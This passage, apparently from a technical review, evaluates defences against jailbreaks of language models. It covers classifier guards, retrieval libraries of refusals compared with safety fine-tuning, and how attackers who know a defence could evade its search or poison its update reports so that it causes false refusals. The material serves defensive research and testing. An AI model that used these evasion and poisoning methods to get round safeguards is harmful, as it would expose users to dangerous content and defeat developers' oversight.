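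The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table. With only one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rate for the oldest system. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. The rates can't be converted into an attack success rate like the earlier 4.4%, because they count distinct attacks that worked on most of the questions, found by people who submitted a very large number of attempts.

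Cunningham and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 1.4% for the probe used on its own, measured on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers. Those attackers had not been working against the probe, so the figure doesn't show how well it resists attackers trying to evade it.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing the final system. Paid testers also found none in the two-stage system without the probe, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system could have similar gaps that its own testers missed.

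Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares it with the earlier *increase* in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All of these rates are very low, and they include correct refusals, so the false refusal rate must be lower still. As with the first version, an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often the system refuses chemists and biologists, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

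*Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its results apply most directly to companies that, like Anthropic, run their own models, because the probe needs the answering model's internal states. A developer who uses someone else's model through an API can't see those states, but can still place a trained guard or a retrieval guard in front of the model.

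### Rapid response in deployment

In its account of the public test, Anthropic says that in real use it could respond to new attacks by looking for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. It did none of this during the test because it wanted participants to attack a fixed system. The account gives no figures on how often or how quickly Anthropic updates its classifiers.

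Anthropic also writes that developers can rapidly adapt the constitution to new attacks. After changing it, they still have to generate new training data, retrain the classifiers and check their refusal rates. Neither paper on the classifiers reports how long this takes. Both measure how well the classifiers work before an update, while Rapid Response measures the benefit of an update in a simulation.

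Other researchers have tried to automate the discovery of new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) presents a guard that learns from its own failures on real traffic, with a person confirming only a few cases. The paper criticises defences that store and retrieve attacks, arguing that they can store an attack only after encountering it and that they generalise poorly to variants. The first objection applies equally to fine-tuning a guard after an attack is reported. The second is only partly consistent with Peng and colleagues' results. On altered attacks, Guard Few-shot did worse than fine-tuning but held up better than two of the other methods.

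The same paper points out that automatic triggers can miss attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* updates its guard only when a prompt looks unlike those the guard was trained on, so a harmful prompt that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. Another system, Lattice, uses an outside classifier to find gaps in its guard, so it misses any gap the classifier misses. Relying less on human reviewers makes such systems faster but also makes it easier for an attacker to insert false examples into the training data.

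A developer could use both kinds of update. They could add a newly reported jailbreak to a retrieval library the same day, while a language model writes variants and the developer trains and tests a new guard. Once the new guard reliably blocks the attack, the developer could remove the entries to keep the library small. None of these papers tests this combination.

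## Training the answering model compared with retrieving examples

A developer who has examples of an attack can also train the answering model on them and leave the guard unchanged. Published work does not clearly show whether this works better than giving the model the same examples when it answers. Researchers have used one dataset, WildJailbreak, in both ways, but in separate studies with different models. One researcher has compared training and retrieval directly for attacks on models that use tools.

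### Training on four kinds of prompt

WildJailbreak's jailbreaks draw on the 5,688 clusters of tactics that the WildTeaming project found in real conversations. To make each one, a language model took a plain request and rewrote it using two to seven tactics chosen at random. For harmful requests, two classifiers then removed rewrites that had drifted off the subject or lost their harmful purpose. The dataset contains four kinds of prompt:

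| Kind of prompt | Number | What one example asks for | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | A list of undercover operatives working abroad | Refusal |
| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | A way to avoid bacteria in raw sushi | Helpful answer |
| Jailbreak, harmful | 82,728 | A patient's therapy records, supposedly for memory research | Refusal |
| Jailbreak form, harmless | 78,706 | Reasons for bias against left-handed people, in coded language | Helpful answer |

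Each harmful jailbreak carries the refusal written for its plain version. Safety Context Retrieval takes the same shortcut when a developer adds an attack.

*WildTeaming at Scale* trained the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse, on 50,000 prompts of each kind mixed with 300,000 general instructions. Training made two passes over this mixture. Other versions of the model were trained with different safety data or none. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The shared templates come from Shen and colleagues' collection.

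| Safety data added | Plain requests | Shared templates | WildJailbreak's jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection | 53.5 | 27.3 | 68.3 |
| Plain harmful requests | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| Harmful jailbreaks | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 |

Training on Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks helped against templates from the same collection but barely helped against jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The last column similarly overstates the benefit of training on WildJailbreak, because the same process produced its training and test jailbreaks. The shared templates are a fairer test of the full dataset, and one in seven attempts with them still worked.

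Adding harmless prompts to the two harmful kinds cut the success rate of the shared templates from 36.7% to 14.0%. This is surprising, since the extra examples all show the model complying. Perhaps they taught it to judge a prompt by the request it contains rather than by its form.

Compared with using no safety data, the full dataset raised false refusals only slightly, from 8.4% to 8.8% on XSTest's harmless questions and from 0.8% to 1.6% on harmless prompts in jailbreak form.

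The model also kept its general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its score on general knowledge (MMLU) stayed at about 50%. Scores fell from 35.0% to 33.0% on school mathematics and from 45.0% to 42.4% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The mathematics scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of only 200 questions, and in a related series of runs they varied between 25.0% and 35.0% with no clear trend. A loss of two or three points would therefore be hard to detect.

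Much smaller amounts of safety data also worked. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general instructions reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks from 72.5% to 9.5%. Adding 60,000 examples reduced it to 2.3%. The model trained with the smaller set wrongly refused 8.8% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, compared with 3.2% for the larger set.

### The plain requests as a library

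The WildTeaming researchers trained a model on only the plain harmful requests, which also make up Safety Context Retrieval's library. The model learned to refuse such requests, but WildJailbreak's jailbreaks still worked 58.2% of the time. The same requests worked much better as a library. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they blocked nearly all of the GCG-T attacks that had worked before, and about half of the PAIR attacks.

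These results don't show that retrieval makes better use of the data, because the experiments differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues protected models that already knew how to refuse, so the retrieved examples may have worked mainly as reminders, whereas the WildTeaming researchers had to teach refusal almost from nothing. The attacks differed too, and Chen and colleagues also put safety instructions around their examples. A fair test, which nobody appears to have run, would train Llama-3.1-8B on the 50,000 plain requests, let a second copy without this training retrieve examples from the same requests, and run the same attacks on both.

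### Retrieving responses to follow and to avoid

The direct comparison concerns agents, language models that can act through tools. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) studies requests that misuse these tools but contain no alarming words. In earlier tests, Llama 3 models refused requests for remote access that included terms such as "hack" or "backdoor", but complied when those terms were left out.

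Halloran built the dataset from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o turned each relevant entry into computer commands, checked whether an agent could carry them out with ten file-handling tools, and wrote a friendly request for the result. This produced 1,150 attacks, of which 115 became the test set. Claude wrote another 1,035 training prompts, which are ordinary requests for help with files.

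Every training prompt has a preferred and a dispreferred response. For an attack, the preferred response is a refusal and the dispreferred one is the tool calls that would carry it out. For a harmless request, the preferred response uses the right tool and the dispreferred one uses its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it.

The retrieval method, RAG-Pref, stores embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred responses in two separate collections. When a query $x$ arrives, the system finds the $k$ nearest entries in each, which form the sets $Z^w$ (preferred) and $Z^l$ (dispreferred). It then adds them to the system prompt with an instruction to follow the first set and avoid the second. The model answers from

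$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x,\; Z^w \succ Z^l),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each possible response $y$ and the symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". Safety Context Retrieval, by contrast, shows only refusals to follow.

*MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), an earlier paper on RAG-Pref, describes the library differently, with harmless requests in the preferred half and attacks in the dispreferred half. Some results are the same in both papers, so it is unclear which library produced them. If the earlier description is right, the model was given no example refusals, only attacks with an instruction to avoid them.

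Halloran also offers a proof that the dispreferred examples add information:

$$I(Y; Z^w, Z^l \mid X) = I(Y; Z^w \mid X) + I(Y; Z^l \mid X, Z^w).$$

Here $I$ measures how much the examples reduce uncertainty about the response $Y$ to a query $X$. The last term can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the dispreferred examples change what the model is likely to write. A positive term doesn't mean the response is safer, since the model could also become more certain to comply. On two general benchmarks, the dispreferred examples accounted for less than 1% of the measured effect of retrieval. The proof therefore does little to explain the large changes in refusal rates.

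### DPO, SafeDPO and OPAD

Halloran compared RAG-Pref with two kinds of preference training. Older preference training first builds a model that scores responses, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the answering model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) explains, leaves out the scoring model and trains on pairs of responses. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, it minimises

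$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before training, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the function that the Embedding method in Rapid Response also uses. The setting $\beta$ controls how sensitive training is to the gap between the two responses.

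Suppose training has doubled the probability of a refusal and halved the probability of the attack. Then $r(y_w)$ is 0.69 and $r(y_l)$ is −0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

SafeDPO also uses labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. According to *BSO* (2026), it swaps the two responses in any pair where the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, then adds a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. In Halloran's data, the preferred response to an attack is always the refusal, so those pairs need no swapping, and any advantage over DPO would have to come mainly from the margin.

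OPAD (On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding) involves no training and no examples. It gives the model a written principle and strengthens the principle's effect on each token. If a token has probability $p$ without the principle and $p_c$ with it, the adjusted probability of the first token is proportional to

$$p_c \left(\frac{p_c}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model would open with a refusal 20% of the time without the principle and 50% of the time with it. With $\beta = 1$, refusing gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.25 and complying gets 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.31. The chance of a refusal rises to 80%.

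### How often the models refused

The table gives the percentage of answers that refused the attack, averaged over ten answers to each of the 115 test attacks. OPAD did not work with Gemma.

| Model | No defence | DPO | SafeDPO | OPAD | RAG-Pref | RAG-Pref + DPO | RAG-Pref + SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | – | 63 | 74 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 43 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
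| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 59 | 28 | 58 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 44 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 41 | 64 | 68 | 64 |

RAG-Pref beat both kinds of training on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest. Its lead on Llama-3.1-8B was about 50 percentage points.

The paper's abstract reports 1.5 times the undefended rate for training alone, 2.9 times for training with OPAD and 3.7 times for training with RAG-Pref. These figures average each model's ratio, so models that started low have the most influence. A rise from 14% to 59% counts as a factor of 4.2, while a rise from 35% to 97% counts as only 2.8. The OPAD average also leaves out Gemma. On the four models that both methods supported, RAG-Pref's factor is about 4.0, so its lead over OPAD is larger than in the abstract.

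The weak results for training are harder to interpret. Halloran tried ten versions of the DPO loss on one model and much longer training on another, and neither helped. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a given answer. *WildTeaming* used that method and got a large gain with only 2,000 examples, about as many as Halloran's training prompts. It started from an unaligned model and tested different attacks, so supervised fine-tuning might not have done as well in Halloran's tests. *Patching LLM Like Software* found that supervised fine-tuning gave limited safety gains without DPO.

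As a control, Halloran also ran standard retrieval, which omits the dispreferred examples. RAG-Pref produced 2.8 times as many refusals on average as standard retrieval, which made two of the models refuse less often than they did with no defence. This supports the concern that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to Safety Context Retrieval's library could encourage compliance. Labelled examples of what to avoid might reduce that risk. Halloran did not test the instruction without examples, or with examples picked at random, so the benefit of the search itself is unknown.

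### Whether training and retrieval add to each other

With RAG-Pref alone, the models refused 62% of the time on average. Adding DPO raised this to 71%, and adding SafeDPO raised it to 77%. Most of that gain came from Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, the averages are 70% for RAG-Pref alone, 75% with DPO and 74% with SafeDPO.

Training Llama-3.2-1B with SafeDPO raised its refusal rate by 25 points, and retrieving examples with RAG-Pref raised it by 13, but using both raised it by 73. A very small model may need training before it can make good use of examples. The three largest models gained at most 4 points from training when they already used retrieval.

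Halloran used the same data for training and for the library, so retrieval gave the trained models no new facts about the attacks. The proposed explanation is that retrieval reminds a model of what it has already learned. That fits Llama-3.2-1B well but the two DeepSeek models less well, since they improved greatly with retrieval even though training had taught them almost nothing.

### Repeated attempts and harmless requests

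As with RePD's random wording, average rates don't show how well the defence holds up under repeated attempts. *MCP Safety Training* therefore also counts *strict* refusals, where the model refuses an attack in all ten answers. Llama-3.1-8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref refused 97% of the time on average but strictly refused only 79.8% of the attacks, so about one attack in five got past it at least once in ten tries. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with RAG-Pref, the average was 64.3% and the strict rate was 19.3%.

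If each answer were an independent draw at 64.3%, the strict rate would be $0.643^{10}$, or about 1%. The much higher measured rate means the model refuses some attacks almost every time and others rarely. Repeating a prompt still helps an attacker, but less than it would if the answers were independent.

The same paper gives average strict rates of 6.7% for DPO, 12.2% for RAG-Pref and 24.1% for the two combined. The DPO figure must be wrong or measure something else, because the paper also gives 8.5% for the undefended models and reports that DPO improved them.

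Refusal rates also do not show whether an attack would have worked. A model that fails to refuse may still call the wrong tool.

There is little evidence on false refusals. In 2025, Halloran tested 171 harmless requests to use the file tools, and nearly all were accepted under every method. A harder test would include an administrator with a good reason to search logs for exposed passwords. The 2026 paper instead tests for lost helpfulness on two general benchmarks, where RAG-Pref improved scores. But for those tests, Halloran filled the library with general conversations, not attacks, so the results don't show how the safety library affects ordinary answers.

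### The cost of updates

Halloran measured computing time for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one graphics processor. DPO training took 13.3 hours, while preparing RAG-Pref's library took about six seconds. Answering the test prompts took 1.4 hours with the DPO-trained model, 1.8 with RAG-Pref and 5.4 with OPAD.

Training costs more at each update, whereas retrieval costs more on every query. Suppose that training takes $T$ hours, that a developer makes $u$ updates to each of $m$ models, and that retrieval adds $\delta$ hours to each of $n$ queries. Retrieval uses more computing time in total once

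$$n\,\delta > u\,m\,T.$$

In Halloran's measurements, retrieval added 0.4 hours over 115 prompts. At that rate, for a single update to a single model, retrieval takes more total time than training after about 3,800 queries, or 38,000 if the timing covered ten answers to each prompt. With ten updates to three models, the threshold is 30 times higher, though a busy service could still pass it quickly. The training time may also be longer than necessary, because performance had stopped improving well before training ended.

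Chen and colleagues argue that frequent fine-tuning is expensive, but whether it takes more computing time than retrieval depends on how many queries the model handles. In the WildTeaming experiments, two passes through 500,000 examples at 32 examples per step took 31,250 steps. When the researchers studied different amounts of safety data, they halved the general data because retraining so many times required a lot of computing.

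As with Class-RAG, these figures leave out the time spent collecting, labelling and testing.

### Forgetting

Chen and colleagues warn about catastrophic forgetting but don't measure it. The WildTeaming experiments can't show whether repeated training causes it, because each version started again from the same base model. They do show that one large round of safety training need not damage general ability when most of the data is ordinary instructions.

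The same experiments suggest that training only on the latest attack would be risky. A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks still answered 32.1% of plain harmful requests. A careful update would therefore also include older attacks, plain requests, harmless prompts and general instructions, so the training set would keep growing.

Preference training also has problems. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training still suffers from severe overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on others. *Patching LLM Like Software* found that DPO on its own made answers safer but worse written. That paper's remedy is to train a small add-on to imitate a safer model's answers, then train it further with DPO.

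With retrieval, a developer can undo a bad update by deleting the entries it added, but new entries can still push useful older ones out of the prompt.

### Using one defence for several models

Training each answering model separately can help some models much more than others. DPO doubled the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B but raised the rates of the two DeepSeek models by only 1 or 2 points. One RAG-Pref library served all five models without changes to their weights. Because RAG-Pref only edits the system prompt, it should also work with commercial models whose weights are private, although Halloran tested it only on open ones.

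Models that share a library still need to be tested individually. With RAG-Pref alone, refusal rates ranged from 28% to 95% across models. Chen and colleagues saw a similar spread with Safety Context Retrieval, which protected Llama much better than Qwen. A company that uses a very small model for simple tasks and a larger one for difficult tasks might reasonably give both the same library and train only the small one.

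## Attackers who know the defence

A library shared by several models is easier to update, but a prompt that gets past its search does so for all of them. Attackers therefore have good reason to study the defence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, describes attackers who know the system prompt, the filtering rules or the detector and optimise their attacks to get around them. It describes such attackers as especially relevant to deployed systems with fixed defences. Updating a retrieval library changes its contents but usually leaves the embedding model and the instructions around the examples the same.

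### What an attacker may know or control

Researchers usually sort attackers by their access to the answering model. Hong and colleagues call access black-box if attackers see only the model's answers, grey-box if they also see limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box if they have the weights. These terms don't cover the parts that retrieval adds. For example, an attacker might have a copy of the embedding model but know nothing about the answering model's weights.

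| What the attacker knows or controls | Part of the defence at stake | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | The search and the model's use of the examples | A refusal doesn't show which examples the search found |
| That the system retrieves examples | Mainly the search | Unfamiliar prompts are likely to match poorly |
| The embedding model | The search | The attacker can compare prompts without contacting the service |
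| The library | The search and the model's use of the examples | The attacker can see which attacks it covers and what the model will read |
| The reports used for updates | The integrity of the library | The attacker can affect the answers that other people get |

An attacker who has the embedding model is also harder to notice, because they can run comparisons on their own computer instead of making failed attempts on a live service, which leave records that a developer can monitor.

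Attackers could already know most of this about the published systems. Chen and colleagues disclose the instructions, embedding model and public dataset behind Safety Context Retrieval, so a developer who copied their setup would keep only the examples it added later private. Attackers could guess many of those too, since the examples would be jailbreaks people had already used.

### How attack success depends on the search

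Let $h$ be the share of attacks for which the system retrieves a fitting example. Let $a$ be the attack success rate with such an example and $b$ the rate without one. Then

$$\text{ASR} = h\,a + (1-h)\,b .$$

With the invented values $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.53$, a search that finds a fitting example 95% of the time ($h = 0.95$) gives an ASR of 0.095 + 0.027, or about 12%. If attackers can lower $h$ to 0.50, the ASR rises to 31.5%. Each 10-point drop in $h$ adds 4.3 points to the ASR.

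Even a perfect search can't bring the ASR below $a$. Qwen complied with about a third of Skeleton Key prompts even though its context very probably contained four matching refusals. An attacker who can't mislead the search can therefore look for wording that the model obeys despite the examples.

The rate $b$ is usually lower than the rate with no defence, because poorly matched refusals still help a little. Refusals of ReNeLLM lowered Skeleton Key's average success rate from 53.4% to 42.5%, while the full retrieval system lowered it to 20.4%. If 42.5% and 20.4% roughly represent $b$ and $a$, an attacker who defeated the search completely would about double the success rate, but not restore it to 53.4%.

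A jailbreak template works partly because of its exact wording, so changing it enough to evade the search may also make it less persuasive, which would lower $b$. PAIR, which has no template to match, worked less often than Skeleton Key on the undefended models, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two attacks used different harmful requests. Nobody has measured how much less effective a jailbreak becomes as it differs more from the entries in a library.

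### Why known attacks say little about the search under pressure

The closest published estimate of $h$ is Chen and colleagues' measurement of retrieval accuracy, which approached 100% for two templates on one set of prompts. An ordinary search returns the same examples each time it receives the same prompt, so it either always finds a fitting example for that prompt or never does. An $h$ of 0.95 therefore means that 5 of every 100 test prompts got no fitting example. An attacker who discovers what those prompts have in common can write every prompt that way, which reduces $h$ to 0 for that attacker even though the published figure is still 0.95.

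Chen and colleagues did not test prompts written to evade the search. Even changes made without knowledge of the defence can weaken it, as inserted punctuation weakened Class-RAG.

Evidence from other defences supports this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 recent defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. None of the 12 retrieves examples of known jailbreaks, so this is indirect evidence about retrieval. But seven of them add text to the prompt or put a filter around the model, as retrieval defences do.

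Nasr and colleagues argue that defences fail because developers build and test them on fixed collections of attacks. In most machine learning, a system that fits its known cases too closely is still useful for similar cases. A defence can't rely on this, because attackers have no reason to use attacks similar to the known ones.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case performance has barely improved. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists measuring the worst case among the main reasons to run such tests. A retrieval defence could block nearly all the jailbreaks that people copy from forums and still fail against one determined attacker, so a developer needs to know whether a test measured average or worst-case performance.

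### What a sound test requires

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has ample computing power. They trace the first assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on cryptography. They don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. That standard is reasonable for the most dangerous subjects, but a developer who mainly wants to stop casual misuse would also want to know how much effort an attack took, which a test can report separately.

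Testers must also design the attack for the defence. Many papers run GCG or PAIR with settings that suit an undefended model, and RePD's test of random wording had this weakness. For a retrieval defence, testers should try to make the search return unsuitable examples, to make the model ignore suitable ones, and to do both at once.

Automated attacks alone are not enough to test a defence. On a selected group of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven, since Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people through an online competition. They advise researchers who can't organise a competition to spend time attacking their own defence and to make it easy for others to attack it.

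Someone should check the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an attack can fool the judge into counting a failure as a success. The judge can also miss harmful responses. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks exactly what the judge would count as harmful and both miss the rest. A retrieval guard and its judge should therefore use different models where possible.

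The test should also measure the defence's drawbacks for users. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy the defence enforces. The protocol measures attack success, how much of the undefended system's usefulness remains, and how much extra work the defence requires. The paper also explains what success or failure would mean for the defences it covers. It is about agents, but the same measurements would suit a retrieval defence for chat.

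A test of retrieval should report $h$, $a$ and $b$ separately, because each needs a different fix. One way would be to run each attack first with the examples the search found, then with examples a person picked as the best match, and finally with random examples. The hand-picked examples would give an estimate of $a$, and the random ones an estimate of $b$. If an attack works even with the hand-picked examples, improving the search won't stop it.

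Attacking one frozen copy of the library would ignore an advantage of retrieval. The attacker moves second, as the title of Nasr and colleagues' paper puts it, but the developer can then respond by adding entries to the library. A fuller test would run in rounds. Attackers would beat the current library, developers would see some of the successful prompts after a realistic delay and add entries, and the attackers would try again. The testers would record how long each new jailbreak took to find and how many harmless prompts the system refused as the library grew.

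Changing the library also makes results harder to repeat. Rando and colleagues describe this problem for commercial models, which companies often update without notice. Anyone testing a retrieval defence would need a dated copy of the library, which the developer could share privately.

Surviving such a test shows only that capable people tried hard to break a defence and failed, not that the defence is secure. The papers on Safety Context Retrieval, RePD and Class-RAG don't report a test that meets this standard.

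### Corrupted reports

Attackers who can influence updates can change the library instead of having to get past it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who corrupted a small share of the jailbreak reports used for a Rapid Response update could make the retrained guard block harmless prompts of a chosen kind or miss harmful ones.

The guard in that experiment was trained on the reports, and a library would behave differently. Training on a bad example can affect how the guard handles prompts that look unlike it. A bad library entry has an effect only when the search retrieves it, and a developer can find and delete it afterwards. Retraining a guard to remove a bad lesson takes longer, and it may be hard to tell which report caused the problem.

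A few bad entries can still do harm. Huang and colleagues measure corruption as a share of all the training data, but for a library the share of the retrieved examples matters more. Updates to Safety Context Retrieval work because the search can find a few new entries in a very large library. It would find bad entries just as easily for prompts that resemble them, and four would be enough to fill every place for examples in the model's prompt.

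False refusals are probably the greater danger, since Class-RAG's guard was much more likely to follow wrong "unsafe" labels than wrong "safe" ones. Safety Context Retrieval stores only refusals, so a bad entry would usually cause the model to refuse something harmless. A rival could try to make a service useless for one subject or one type of document. If the developer removed the defence to stop the complaints, the service would be exposed to ordinary jailbreaks again.

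### Checking new entries

The brief human check of replies in Safety Context Retrieval would not catch a polite refusal of a harmless request. The developer normally supplies the harmful requests and takes only the wrapping from the report, so a harmless request in the report would not be added as an example. But if the wrapping is ordinary text, such as the layout of a common business form, the new entries will match harmless prompts that use the same layout.

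Developers could check for this before an update goes live by running the search on a large sample of harmless prompts and counting how often it returns the new entries. Entries that turn up often would need a closer look. Developers could also wait for reports from several unconnected users, much as LiSA requires supporting cases before it relies on a rule, but a patient attacker can open several accounts.

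Huang and colleagues tested an automatic check in which a language model inspected each report before the system used it. The check wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean reports and missed 10.3% of corrupted ones. If every corrupted report were equally likely to be missed, attackers would need to submit about ten times as many to get the same number accepted, and the surge of flagged reports would be a warning. But the miss rate varied with the type of corruption and was 24.1% for one type.

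Trying to repair the flagged reports worked badly. The cleaning step deleted everything in 35% of the cases that the check caught and left traces of the corruption in 56%. Discarding a suspicious report and looking for another example of the same jailbreak is probably safer.

They also replaced the model that writes variants with Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. In the one case they tested, the share of harmless law questions the guard blocked fell from 98% to 0%. However, the test used a fixed set of corrupted reports written by hand, and a version of SecAlign was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues got past. This countermeasure would also matter for a library if a language model writes some of the entries, as in the retrieval method that Peng and colleagues tested.

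### Limiting what a bad entry can do

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed a method designed for answering factual questions that can guarantee a result even when some of the retrieved text is malicious. It splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer once from each group, and combines the answers so that no single group has much influence.

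The idea is easiest to see with a guard that gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. Suppose it judges a prompt ten times, each time with one of ten retrieved examples, and eight of the verdicts are "unsafe". An attacker who replaces one of the ten examples can change at most one verdict, so the vote is still at least seven to three. In general, the majority is certain to survive $k'$ bad examples if

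$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k',$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading and the losing verdict. Here 8 − 2 = 6, so the verdict would survive two bad examples, whatever they contained. Three could produce a tie.

Free text is harder to combine than votes. One of Xiang and colleagues' methods counts the keywords in the separate answers, keeps the frequent ones, and asks the model to write a final answer from those. On questions about recent news, their system answered 71% correctly without an attack, about the same as the 69% for an ordinary system. They could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions against any attacker within the limits they set. They focused on cases with one bad passage among ten.

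This guarantee would only partly apply to a jailbreak library. It requires useful passages to outnumber bad ones, so it no longer holds if an attacker fills most of the retrieved places. More importantly, Xiang and colleagues protect an honest user who asks a question, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and writes the prompt that determines what the search returns. If the search finds nothing relevant, there are no good examples to protect. The method therefore addresses corrupted entries but does nothing to keep $h$ high. It also multiplies the number of times the guard must run.

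### Randomness and extra layers

A developer could make the defence harder to predict, for instance by choosing at random between two embedding models for each query, so that attackers couldn't be sure which examples the search would return. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) gives the main objection in its title. As with RePD's random wording, attackers get new chances by repeating a prompt, and testers need many repetitions to measure the defence. If the developer instead chose one model at random for each account, repeating a prompt would no longer help attackers, but opening more accounts still would.

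Adding a second defence looks more promising. Suppose that 30% of a fixed set of attacks get past a retrieval defence and 20% get past a separate filter. If the two fail independently, 6% get past both. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the retrieval defence, 20% do. An attacker who knows about both defences will look for prompts that get past both, so multiplying the two rates gives too optimistic an estimate. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks, though they still recommend filters as a way to block less skilled attackers that takes little compute.

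The overlap should be smaller when the layers examine different things. A prompt written to resemble nothing in the library can still produce an answer about a forbidden subject, and a classifier that reads the answer might catch it. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that systems with many safeguards have protected users from harmful content, but they worry that these systems are too complicated, and kept too secret, for outside researchers to test properly.

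### Speed in place of robustness

Peng and colleagues already assume that some attackers will get through when they argue for responding quickly. They point out that a decade of work and thousands of papers on a similar problem in image recognition brought only limited progress.

Whether speed is enough depends on how long attackers need to find a replacement. Suppose that a jailbreak works for $D + U$ days, the time to notice it and the time to update the defence, and that attackers then need $T$ days to find another. The share of time during which they have a working jailbreak is

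$$\frac{D + U}{D + U + T}.$$

With the invented values $D = 20$, $U = 5$ and $T = 5$, the share is 83%. Cutting the update time to an hour only lowers it to 80%. If the developer also notices each attack within two days, it falls to 29%. But if attackers can then find a new variant in an hour, it rises to 98%. A fast response can make up for some weakness in the defence, but not if attackers can get around each update almost immediately. The formula also assumes that attackers look for one jailbreak at a time, whereas a careful attacker might keep a few in reserve.

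Checking new entries also slows updates. In the example with two-day detection, an extra day per update would raise the share from 29% to 38%. Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated data all at once. Their experiments show that these aims conflict in the guards they tested, but don't prove that every design must give one up. A library offers one possible compromise, because a developer can add an entry immediately, flag it as provisional, and delete it if it fails later checks.

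## Jailbreaks that change over time, and other shifts

Prompts also change outside studies of the defence. People drop jailbreaks that have stopped working, edit others, write in different languages and find new harmless uses for a model. Each change is a distribution shift that can lower the share of attacks for which a search finds a fitting example, or make the search match harmless prompts to attacks.

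### How each kind of change affects the search

| Change | What the search tends to return | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A new family of attacks | Requests on the same subject, or loosely related jailbreaks | Little specific help until a developer adds entries |
| A variant of a known attack | The original, if enough of its wording survives | Protection weakens as the wording changes |
| Another language or format | Depends heavily on the embedding model | Uneven protection |
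| A harmless prompt that resembles an attack | The attack | More false refusals |

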